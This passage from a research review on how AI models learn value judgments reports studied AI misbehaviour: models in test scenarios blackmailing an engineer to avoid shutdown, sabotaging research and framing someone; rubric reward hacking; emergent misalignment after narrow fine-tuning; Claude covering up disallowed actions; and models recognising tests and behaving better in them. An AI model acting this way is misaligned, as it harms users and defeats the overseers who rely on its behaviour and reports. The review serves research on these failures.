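But a test that uses rubrics favors a model trained on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the results in two ways, starting with a search for mistakes by the judge. During training on medical and scientific questions, a panel of three stronger language models re-marked the answers against the same rubrics. With a weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. By the end of training in medicine, all three panel members rejected 65% of the credits the model had newly gained, up from 39% near the start. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give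 full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

They then looked for faults in the rubrics themselves by having the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

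Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it can mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the panel members are language models that may share some of the judge's preferences. Even so, the same panel reversed its verdict when it judged without the rubrics, so the rubrics must have left out something that affected its judgment.

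Researchers have proposed several ways to repair rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the problem in the dog-burial example, where a reply can make up for missing the essential criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets all of them. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice, and proposes revising the rubric during training in response to the model's replies. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts. It also describes *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a method that omits a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. These methods make a rubric harder to exploit, but a person or a model still has to notice what it omits.

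### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compares examples with reasons most directly. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, language models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, three such tests, in which it had a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average across the three tests, it did so 22% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different material.

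| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with replies that behave well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with replies that also discuss ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, the researchers generated replies with the model itself and kept only those in which it behaved well. Choosing replies with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to the reward model being poor at judging how an AI should act in such situations. For the third row, they gave the model extra instructions while it generated replies, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. These replies more often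 explained why the misconduct would be wrong.

The advice in the last row is much less like the tests. In the training data, a person facing a dilemma asks Claude what to do, whereas in the tests Claude faces the dilemma itself and can act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit of its behavior. Training on test-like cases had reduced misconduct on the tests without improving results in such audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was solved.

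Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing good behavior is often not enough, and that teaching the principles behind it can work better. Their comparisons support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions may have changed what the model did in its replies as well as how it explained itself. For the advice, Claude also rewrote every answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unrewritten answers also gave advice on the same dilemmas, so the benefit depended on the quality of the answers and not only on their format. But the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons.

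The material also combines all three kinds of teaching. Each answer is an example, was rewritten using criteria from the constitution, and includes reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that principles and examples together seemed to work best.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was designed around the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. However, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it had not fully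 taken on the character it had read about.

These results come from one company's models and a small set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully know why the methods work. The tests measure what a model does, whereas the story upvote results measure how well a model predicts a judgment, so the two sets of results can't show whether reasons would close an articulability gap. Training a model on reasons also doesn't show that it will change its judgment when given a new reason.

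### Using criteria and examples to check each other

People can read written criteria. If a rubric rewards short paragraphs, an editor can see this and delete the line, while a reward model may favor them too without anyone knowing. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied were just as readable, but their problems came from what they left out. Examples can reveal such omissions, because people penalize a rambling answer even if nobody has told them to.

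A developer can therefore train one predictor on examples, build another from criteria, and look at the cases where they disagree. Spangher and colleagues did this to find new criteria. They showed a language model texts that the two predictors had ranked differently and asked it what might explain the difference. Each feature it proposed was then classified as a criterion of quality or a shortcut.

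Statistical tests helped with the sorting. For instance, if a feature still predicted upvotes after the researchers scrambled the word order, it could not be measuring the pace of the plot. But the tests could not settle every case. Spangher and colleagues point out that whether length is part of what readers value, or only an accident of how the data came about, is a decision about what "good" means. Similarly, if people labeled insults as crueler when they contained swear words, a developer teaching a model to recognize cruelty would have to decide whether swearing is part of what makes an insult cruel or a shortcut the model should learn to ignore.

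## Testing learned value judgments on unfamiliar cases

A developer who decides that swearing is a shortcut still has to find out whether the model relies on it. This requires testing the model on cases unlike the training examples, such as a polite remark meant to humiliate someone.

In a study of category learning, Casale, Roeder and Ashby taught people to sort striped discs by a boundary that is hard to put into words. The skill did not carry over to discs outside the range they had trained on. If value judgments behave the same way, a model's judgments will be good on cases similar to its training examples but poor on unfamiliar ones.

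The second prediction is based on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict a large amount of text. If labels only have to identify a concept the model already has, as Yudkowsky's critics argued about smiles, the model might apply that concept to cases that look nothing like the labeled examples.

According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of OLMo-2, an openly published model, can tell moral statements from neutral ones, and its accuracy levels off early in pretraining. The classifier succeeds even at the model's first layer, which has done little more than look up the words. Vocabulary may therefore be enough for this task, which is easier than telling a cruel remark from a blunt one.

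### Training on bad code

Researchers accidentally found the most striking evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

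Others have since produced it in many models using wrong medical advice, risky financial advice, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Malicious material isn't always necessary. *Position* (2026), which argues that claims about misaligned models need stronger evidence, reports tests of models fine-tuned on odd but harmless tastes. Each model answered each of eight questions 150 times. A language model graded the answers, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

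| Training material | Coherent answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 (5.9%) |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 (4.5%) |

For comparison, the paper cites a rate of 4.0% from another team that used deliberately bad code. The misconduct turns up on many topics, but about 95% of coherent answers in these experiments didn't count as misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues point out that rates like these change with the questions, the grader and the cutoff, and that a damaged model can be mistaken for a malicious one. They therefore built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. They applied it to eight models and 13 training sets. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misconduct.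 The spread of misconduct to other subjects must therefore have come from the content of the answers, since the comparison models were also fine-tuned on the same topics.

Two models that misbehave at nearly the same overall rate could still do so in quite different ways. An earlier study that Domingues and colleagues cite found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tended to recommend harmful things. If training had caused a general switch from good to evil, the models' misbehavior wouldn't reflect the training material so clearly.

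### How far the misconduct reaches

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model learned in pretraining. Others attribute it to the intention that the training data implies, or to features of the training process. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. This fits the first explanation, but it would also fit most versions of the other two.

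In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the misconduct fades as questions get less like the training data, which bears more directly on the two predictions. They took 822 real user prompts that could have harmful answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity before fine-tuning and measured its distance from the average activity for the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were.

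The nearer prompts drew worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. For three of the four training sets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave. For the fourth, insecure code, the nearer prompts weren't more open-ended but still drew worse answers.

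Li and colleagues also changed the format of some training sets while keeping the content, turning bad medical advice into small computer functions and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If the models had simply learned to be harmful, the format should have mattered much less.

Both predictions may be partly right. The gradual decline with distance fits the first, since the context model would produce it. But the distances are between a pretrained model's representations, and a model that has read millions of requests for advice may represent a question about blood donation and one about making money as similar, even though a person would see little in common between them. So similarity to the examples can limit the spread while pretraining determines what counts as similar.

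Two other studies suggest the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread broadly but unevenly, and could partly predict a fine-tuned model's score on a question from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the correction depended on the length of the responses, which was a shortcut here too.

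### Whether good behavior spreads as well

If a few bad examples can change a model broadly, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, each designed to call for a trait such as honesty or caution, with its own criteria for a good reply. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then used 53 separately built tests to compare it with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of the tests, and its average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while three showed a significant decline.

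Their more telling experiment trained a model only on health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. We would not expect this from a learner that judged new cases by their surface similarity to stored health cases. However, the model's gain on a test of general misalignment, from 0.84 to 0.88, could be due to chance.

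Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the work independently in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main findings with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an overall assessment in a post about research plans, so it can't be weighed like an experiment. But the team investigates real misconduct by Claude, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and sees failures that published tests may miss. The assessment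 also agrees with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score and little else.

Some repairs do carry over to new cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in each case the test was for the same fault that the training had targeted, so the methods had to generalize less far than from health advice to cheating at code.

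A model can also pick up a habit from examples that don't display it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini picked up by imitating another model's replies, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts left these habits in place, but keeping the prompts and having a different model write the replies removed them. A developer who deletes every visibly cruel example may therefore still end up with a model that has learned cruelty from the remaining ones.

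*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a mathematical model, meant for employees and children as well as AI, in which the effects of training can spread widely or narrowly. A trainer prescribes actions in some situations. The agent takes those actions and adjusts its own bias to make them less unpleasant, while also trying to stay true to its old preferences. In untrained situations it follows the new bias. How far the effects spread therefore depends on which biases the agent can have. An agent that can only be more or less cautious everywhere will become careful with money if it is trained to be careful with medicines. If it can have a separate bias for every situation, only its attitude to medicines will change. Fine-tuning experiments can be read as tests of which kind of agent a language model resembles, and so far the answer seems to vary with the data.

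### Judging new cases

The experiments on misalignment mostly measure what a model does, but a model can judge correctly and still act badly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests judgment and action separately, using two versions of each scenario with the same facts, one about a third person and one about "you". In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the person should make the honest entry in a record, but it made the false entry in 20 of 32 attempts when playing that person. Broad misconduct after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model's idea of harm has changed.

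Researchers have tested moral judgment separately for years. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in the early 2020s, covers justice, duties, virtue, utilitarianism and common sense. Its common-sense items include short first-person statements labeled acceptable or unacceptable. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) quotes an acceptable example, "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people", and an unacceptable one about smothering a crying baby. Delphi, a language model from the same period trained to give moral verdicts, predicted common moral intuitions well.

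High scores on such material turned out to be weaker evidence of good moral judgment than they seemed. In 2022 Joshua Albrecht and colleagues showed that language models could reach "superhuman" accuracy on ethics datasets while making basic moral mistakes that people rarely make. The researchers could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing its moral content. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and adds that test scenarios usually contain little except the facts that matter, so the scenario's writer has already picked those facts out for the model.

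Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published scenarios. In the second, they answered the same questions about 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o had rewritten these to remove morally loaded words, and they mixed the facts that mattered with irrelevant details. In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without an answer key. The table shows how often raters would be expected to prefer a model's answer to the human one when asked which better identified the morally important features. The percentages are converted from the published scores using the formula that reward models use, and a dash means no significant difference from the human answers.

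| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four models beat the human answers on the published scenarios. On the new scenarios, none did, and three did worse than people. The models fell short there mainly in noticing and weighing the facts, and none differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

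The second experiment changed several things at once, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized the published cases. The scenarios were new, no longer used loaded words, and contained more clutter, and any one of these changes could explain the drop. The human answers and the raters were also new. Because the human answers serve as the zero point, better human answers would look the same as worse model answers. The experiment is a good reason to test models on cluttered cases, but all six models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

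Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, but raters didn't significantly prefer their answers to the public's on any question. This complicates the search for experts to supply labels. Either the philosophers had no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or raters without their training couldn't recognize it.

Later work separates training cases from test cases more cleanly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains models to argue about dilemmas from literature, with the model supplying its own reward, then tests them on three other sets of material. The first checks whether a verdict stays the same when the order of the options is reversed. The second has 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, where a model may just side with the poster. The third pairs 709 classical fables with rewritten versions. The paper's subtitle calls the models "decisive but pliable", and a test of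 consistency alone would have missed the pliability.

### A test with four variants

A developer can learn more by making each test case a small family of related scenes. Suppose a panel has labeled scenes from home and school as cruel or not cruel, and a model has trained on them. The following family starts with a home or school scene.

| Variant | Case | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ruth's brother stammers and has asked her never to imitate it. She imitates it at dinner while he is telling a story. | Cruel |
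| New surface, same moral facts | On a video call, an engineer copies the halting speech of another engineer, who once begged him not to. She is in the middle of a report. | Cruel |
| Same surface, one moral fact changed | Ruth's brother stammers and has asked her to imitate it, as practice for their comedy act. She imitates it at dinner while he is telling a story. | Not cruel |
| A case the judges never considered | Ruth's brother stammered and has died. At dinner she has a program tell a story in his voice, stammer included. | None yet |

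The two predictions differ on the middle variants. A learner that compares wording will be unsure about the engineers, because nothing in training looks like a video call. It will confidently call the comedy practice cruel, because the closest example, the original, differs by only a few words. A learner that has the concept will get both right. A third learner might get the engineers right and the comedy practice wrong, because it has learned the rule "imitating a stammer is cruel" and ignores what the brother wants. This learner applies the wrong concept widely, and an average over unfamiliar cases could easily hide that.

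Changing the surface details of a case can accidentally change a moral fact. The second variant has two engineers of equal rank because a boss who mocks an employee is also abusing power, and judges might rightly find that worse. New judges should therefore label each variant without seeing the others. If they disagree about whether the new details matter, the family of variants isn't a fair test.

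Scoring whole families reveals shortcuts. A model that always answers "cruel" gets two of the first three variants right, but never all three. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The developer should also write an equal number of families that start from a harmless scene, so that always answering "cruel" is right only half the time overall.

Nobody has labeled anything like the fourth variant, but the developer can ask a new panel to judge it afterward. If nine out of ten judges agree, the developer can use their answer as a consensus label and compare the model's answer with it to test how far its learning generalizes. If the panel splits evenly, the concept may have open texture at this point, and marking the model right or wrong would only record which side the developer prefers. The developer can still check whether the model's probability reflects the split.

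Existing tests contain parts of this design. The rewritten fables are meant to check whether a model responds to a change in the story. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) presents ten scenarios in two wordings each, and varies ten others by attributes such as race, age and criminal history. It has no human labels, so it can detect inconsistent verdicts but not consistently wrong ones. Its second set also shows why someone has to decide beforehand which changes should affect a verdict, since a criminal record might reasonably matter when deciding whom to trust with keys, while race shouldn't matter when judging a theft.

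Models may also recognize that they are taking a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in them. When researchers partly suppressed that awareness inside the model, its rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. Two-sentence cases like those about Ruth are easy to recognize as tests, so a developer should also place the same facts in ordinary material, such as a long email thread that the model has to summarize.

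### Which prediction fits, and what pretraining hides

| Result | Fits better | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code changes answers on unrelated topics | Concepts from pretraining | Rates depend heavily on the questions and the format of the data |
| Misconduct fades with distance from the training prompts | Learning that stays near its examples | Pretraining determined the distances |
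| Health training reduces cheating in code | Concepts from pretraining | Outside replication worked well on only one model |
| Anthropic's efforts to shape character often work only in narrow contexts | Learning that stays near its examples | An overall assessment, not a measurement |
| Models overlook important facts in new, cluttered scenarios | Learning that stays near its examples | Older models, and several changes at once |

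The first and third results contradict the strong form of the first prediction, that a model's learning stops near its examples, as people's did with the discs. The strong form of the second prediction also fails, because if a model had simply identified the intended concept, its response wouldn't depend so much on whether the same bad advice came as conversation or as code.

Nobody can tell from these experiments how unfamiliar the test cases were to the models. In the disc experiments, the experimenters knew everything their participants had seen in training, but most developers don't publish their models' pretraining data. If that data often describes people who plant flaws in software and also wish others harm, then the model already associates insecure code with violence, and generalizing from one to the other is a smaller step than it seems.

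The same uncertainty affects tests of judgment. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the MoralChoice dataset partly because its dilemmas are new, unlike trolley problems, which people have discussed online for years. But MoralChoice appeared in 2023, so newer models' training data may well include it. A model can't have memorized the exact words of cases written after its training ended, but its training data may still include many arguments about similar behavior, such as mocking a stammer.

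A developer can at least run all four variants on the model before and after the value training. If the model got the engineers and the comedy act right before the training, the labeled examples don't explain those correct answers. When a model's training data is published, as with the OLMo series, researchers can also search it for cases like the ones in the test.

A better test would control what the model knows. Anthropic reports that teaching models the content of a written specification of their behavior, before the usual alignment training, improves how they generalize from that training. The same approach could separate the two predictions. Researchers would take two copies of a model, train one on additional text about a concept that is rare in its pretraining data, and then train both on identical labeled examples. If only the copy trained on the additional text correctly judges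 cases with new surfaces and cases with changed facts, that text explains the difference, since the labels were the same.

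## Deciding which cases to hand back to people

A developer who can't make a model reliable on unfamiliar cases can have it pass some of them to a person. Chick sexers did something similar when they showed doubtful birds to one another. Handing cases over works only if the model can pick out many of the cases it would get wrong and the people who receive them do better than the model on them.

### Answering only above a threshold

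Engineers call this selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out how to trade the cost of a mistake against the cost of declining to answer. In the usual setup, the learner gives each case x a confidence score c(x) and answers only if the score reaches a threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = the share of all cases with c(x) ≥ τ

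selective accuracy = the share of those answered cases with f(x) = y

Raising τ usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage, so neither number is enough to judge a method by itself. A model could reach 100% accuracy by answering only one easy question. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods by their error at the same coverage.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. A small open model, Qwen-7B, answered multiple-choice science questions. One score was the probability the model gave its own words, and the other came from asking the model to check its answer. Among the 80% of answers with the highest scores, 36.9% were wrong with the first score and 27.1% with the second. A developer willing to accept 10% errors could have let the model answer 0.9% of the questions with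 the first score and 46.3% with the second. But on a test of truthfulness, the self-check made two other models worse.

### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored each stated probability p by (p − 1)² if the answer was right and p² if it was wrong, so lower averages are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% averages 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than the guesser.

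A confidence threshold can't pick out which cases to hand back to people if a model gives nearly all its answers the same confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more and was closer to its actual accuracy.

Confidence can also be useful even when it is far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other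 70. Nine successes are too few to measure this difference precisely, but the results show why a developer should set the threshold τ by checking how often answers above it were right, rather than by assuming that 75% confidence means a 75% chance of being right.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a closer parallel to handing cases back to people, in which one model's uncertain cases went to another model. JEV is a cheap model that judges other models' replies and returns a probability for each possible verdict. It was right on 55.1% of the judgments where its confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8% of those where its confidence was 1. The researchers fixed a confidence threshold in advance and passed the 31% of 1,610 new comparisons that fell below it to GPT-6. Together, the two models were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

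Confidence stopped being a useful signal when the models had to spot made-up content in general answers without a reference text. JEV and two GPT models were right only 53.5% to 56% of the time, with average confidence between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence was useless for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Judgments of cruelty have no reference text either, so a developer can't assume that a model's confidence will show which of them are likely to be wrong.

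### Distance from the training examples

A low summed similarity to the training examples can reveal an unfamiliar case even when the model's confidence is high. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this with guard models, which judge whether a conversation with an AI is safe. They trained their own guard model on data that left out seven kinds of misconduct, such as extreme flattery and lying about a failed software tool. Their distance score measures how far the model's internal activity during a conversation is from its typical activity during safe training conversations, relative to how much that activity normally varies. They set every detector to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

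| Detector | Familiar misconduct caught | Unfamiliar misconduct caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Five guard models | 90.3% | 37.1% | 0% |
| Stated uncertainty alone | 32.4% | 10.3% | – |
| Guard model and stated uncertainty | 91.2% | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard model and distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples added | – | 44.8% | 7.6% |

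Distance helped more than stated uncertainty, but the combined detector still missed over half of the unfamiliar misconduct. It also flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili, because it measures how unusual a conversation is rather than how harmful it is. Adding 20 examples removed most of these false alarms.

The guard model caught none of the insecure code, and adding distance raised the detection rate to only 1.8%. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's internal activity can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. These were fairly small models, and larger ones did better.

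### Disagreement among models

Disagreement among copies of a model can also reveal cases that the training labels didn't settle, unless the copies all learned the same wrong rule. Feng's five guard models gave such similar scores that using all five worked no better than using one.

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. Sorting by animal and sorting by background then both give the right label for every training photograph. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) address this problem by training one network with two output layers, or heads. Both heads must fit the labels, but training also makes their answers as statistically independent as possible on unlabeled photographs from a new source. The heads should then disagree about a cow in the desert, and a person can show which head to keep by labeling that one photograph.

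The test used photographs of water birds and land birds. In the training photographs, every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, two ordinary models reached 34.8% accuracy. The method reached 82.4%, with people labeling 16 of the photographs on which its heads' predictions differed most.

The same method could separate "imitating a stammer is cruel" from "imitating a stammer is cruel if the person minds". The two rules imply different labels for the scene in which Ruth's brother asks her to imitate him for their comedy act, so labeling it would teach the model more than labeling another ordinary insult. But the developer must already have unlabeled scenes of the unfamiliar kind, and both heads may still be wrong.

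Comparing models from different developers is easier. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability one small model assigned to another's answer. On a broad exam, this identified wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

However, disagreement between models can't reveal a misconception that they all share, and it may be a less useful signal when the models are better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was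 right on 90.5%.

### What handing back is worth

Suppose a model judges 1,000 cases. It is right on 95% of the 900 familiar ones and 60% of the 100 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 915, or 91.5%. A detector then hands 80 of the unfamiliar cases back to experts, along with 45 familiar ones by mistake. The experts are right on 70% of unfamiliar cases and 97% of familiar ones.

| Who judges | Cases | Expected right answers | Accuracy |
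|---|---|---|---|
| Model, familiar | 855 | 812.25 | 95% |
| Model, unfamiliar | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| **Model, all it keeps** | **875** | **824.25** | **94.2%** |
| Experts, familiar | 45 | 43.65 | 97% |
| Experts, unfamiliar | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| **Model and experts** | **1,000** | **923.9** | **92.4%** |

The developer could truthfully report 94.2% accuracy at 87.5% coverage. But experts still have to judge the other 125 cases, and accuracy on all 1,000 rises by less than one percentage point. The experts raise accuracy by 10 percentage points on 80 of the 125 cases and by two points on the other 45, which adds 8.9 right answers in total.

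A better detector would hardly help. If it handed back exactly the 100 unfamiliar cases, total accuracy would reach only 92.5%. With the original detector, total accuracy would reach 94.0% if experts were right on 90% of unfamiliar cases, but would fall to 90.8% if they were right on only half, which is worse than leaving everything to the model. Low expert accuracy on unfamiliar cases is a real risk, since dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin and ordinary people did worse than chance on generated faces. The calculation assumes that the detector can't identify which unfamiliar cases the model gets wrong. If it can, handing cases back would help more.

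A case being unfamiliar isn't enough reason to hand it back. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. To apply it, the developer has to measure both the experts' and the model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

### Cases with no settled answer

That rule assumes a right answer, which some value judgments may not have. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less on which action was right (kappa about 0.32 to 0.36), even though they could read the consequences. If a model hands such a dilemma to one reviewer, the answer may depend on who that reviewer is.

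The signals used to decide which cases to hand back to people may also get weaker. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study in which confidence and disagreement among models both became almost useless on ambiguous questions.

Besides labeling a case, a human reviewer can ask for a missing fact, give a reason, and discuss the case with others who disagree. Spangher and colleagues suggest leaving judgments to people where models can't learn the tacit part. They mention food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions under one written code. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

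Reviewers can then record their decision and the reason for it, for use in later cases. For example, a panel might review the dinner at which Ruth has a program tell a story in her dead brother's voice, stammer included, and decide that it was cruel because Ruth's mother had begged her not to do it. If another family later asks to hear a dead man's voice at his funeral, the recorded reason suggests that this is not cruel, while the label "cruel" alone might suggest that it is.

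### How precedent extends a concept

Courts in common-law countries extended the concept of negligence, or careless harm, in roughly this way. In 1842 an English court held that a coachman injured by a defective mail coach could not sue the man responsible for maintaining it, because the two had no contract with each other. In 1932 the House of Lords considered the case of May Donoghue, a Scottish woman who said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with anyone. The court ruled that a manufacturer must take reasonable care toward the people who will use its product. Lord Atkin reasoned more broadly that people must avoid carelessness that they can foresee would injure those closely affected by it.

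Later judges worked out how widely this reason applied. In 1935 a court applied it to woolen underwear containing a chemical that had given the wearer dermatitis. This was a small extension, because that buyer couldn't have discovered the defect either. In 1963 the House of Lords accepted that a speaker could also be liable for careless words, such as a bank's statement about a customer's finances, but only if the speaker had taken on some responsibility for them. The judges added this limit because words can spread much further than a bottle of ginger beer.

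A judge who doesn't want to follow an earlier decision can distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. The judge can do this because the decision records the facts and the reasons. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes a similar procedure for people and AI, which is to retrieve past cases, select the ones that apply, and decide from those instead of from abstract guidelines. Selecting the right cases is the hard part. The comedy practice looks more like Ruth's original mockery than the engineers' video call does, so a search by resemblance would find the wrong precedent.

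The legal model has other weaknesses too:

- **Bad decisions last.** The rule from the coachman's case stood in the way of injured people for 90 years. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that precedent makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with.
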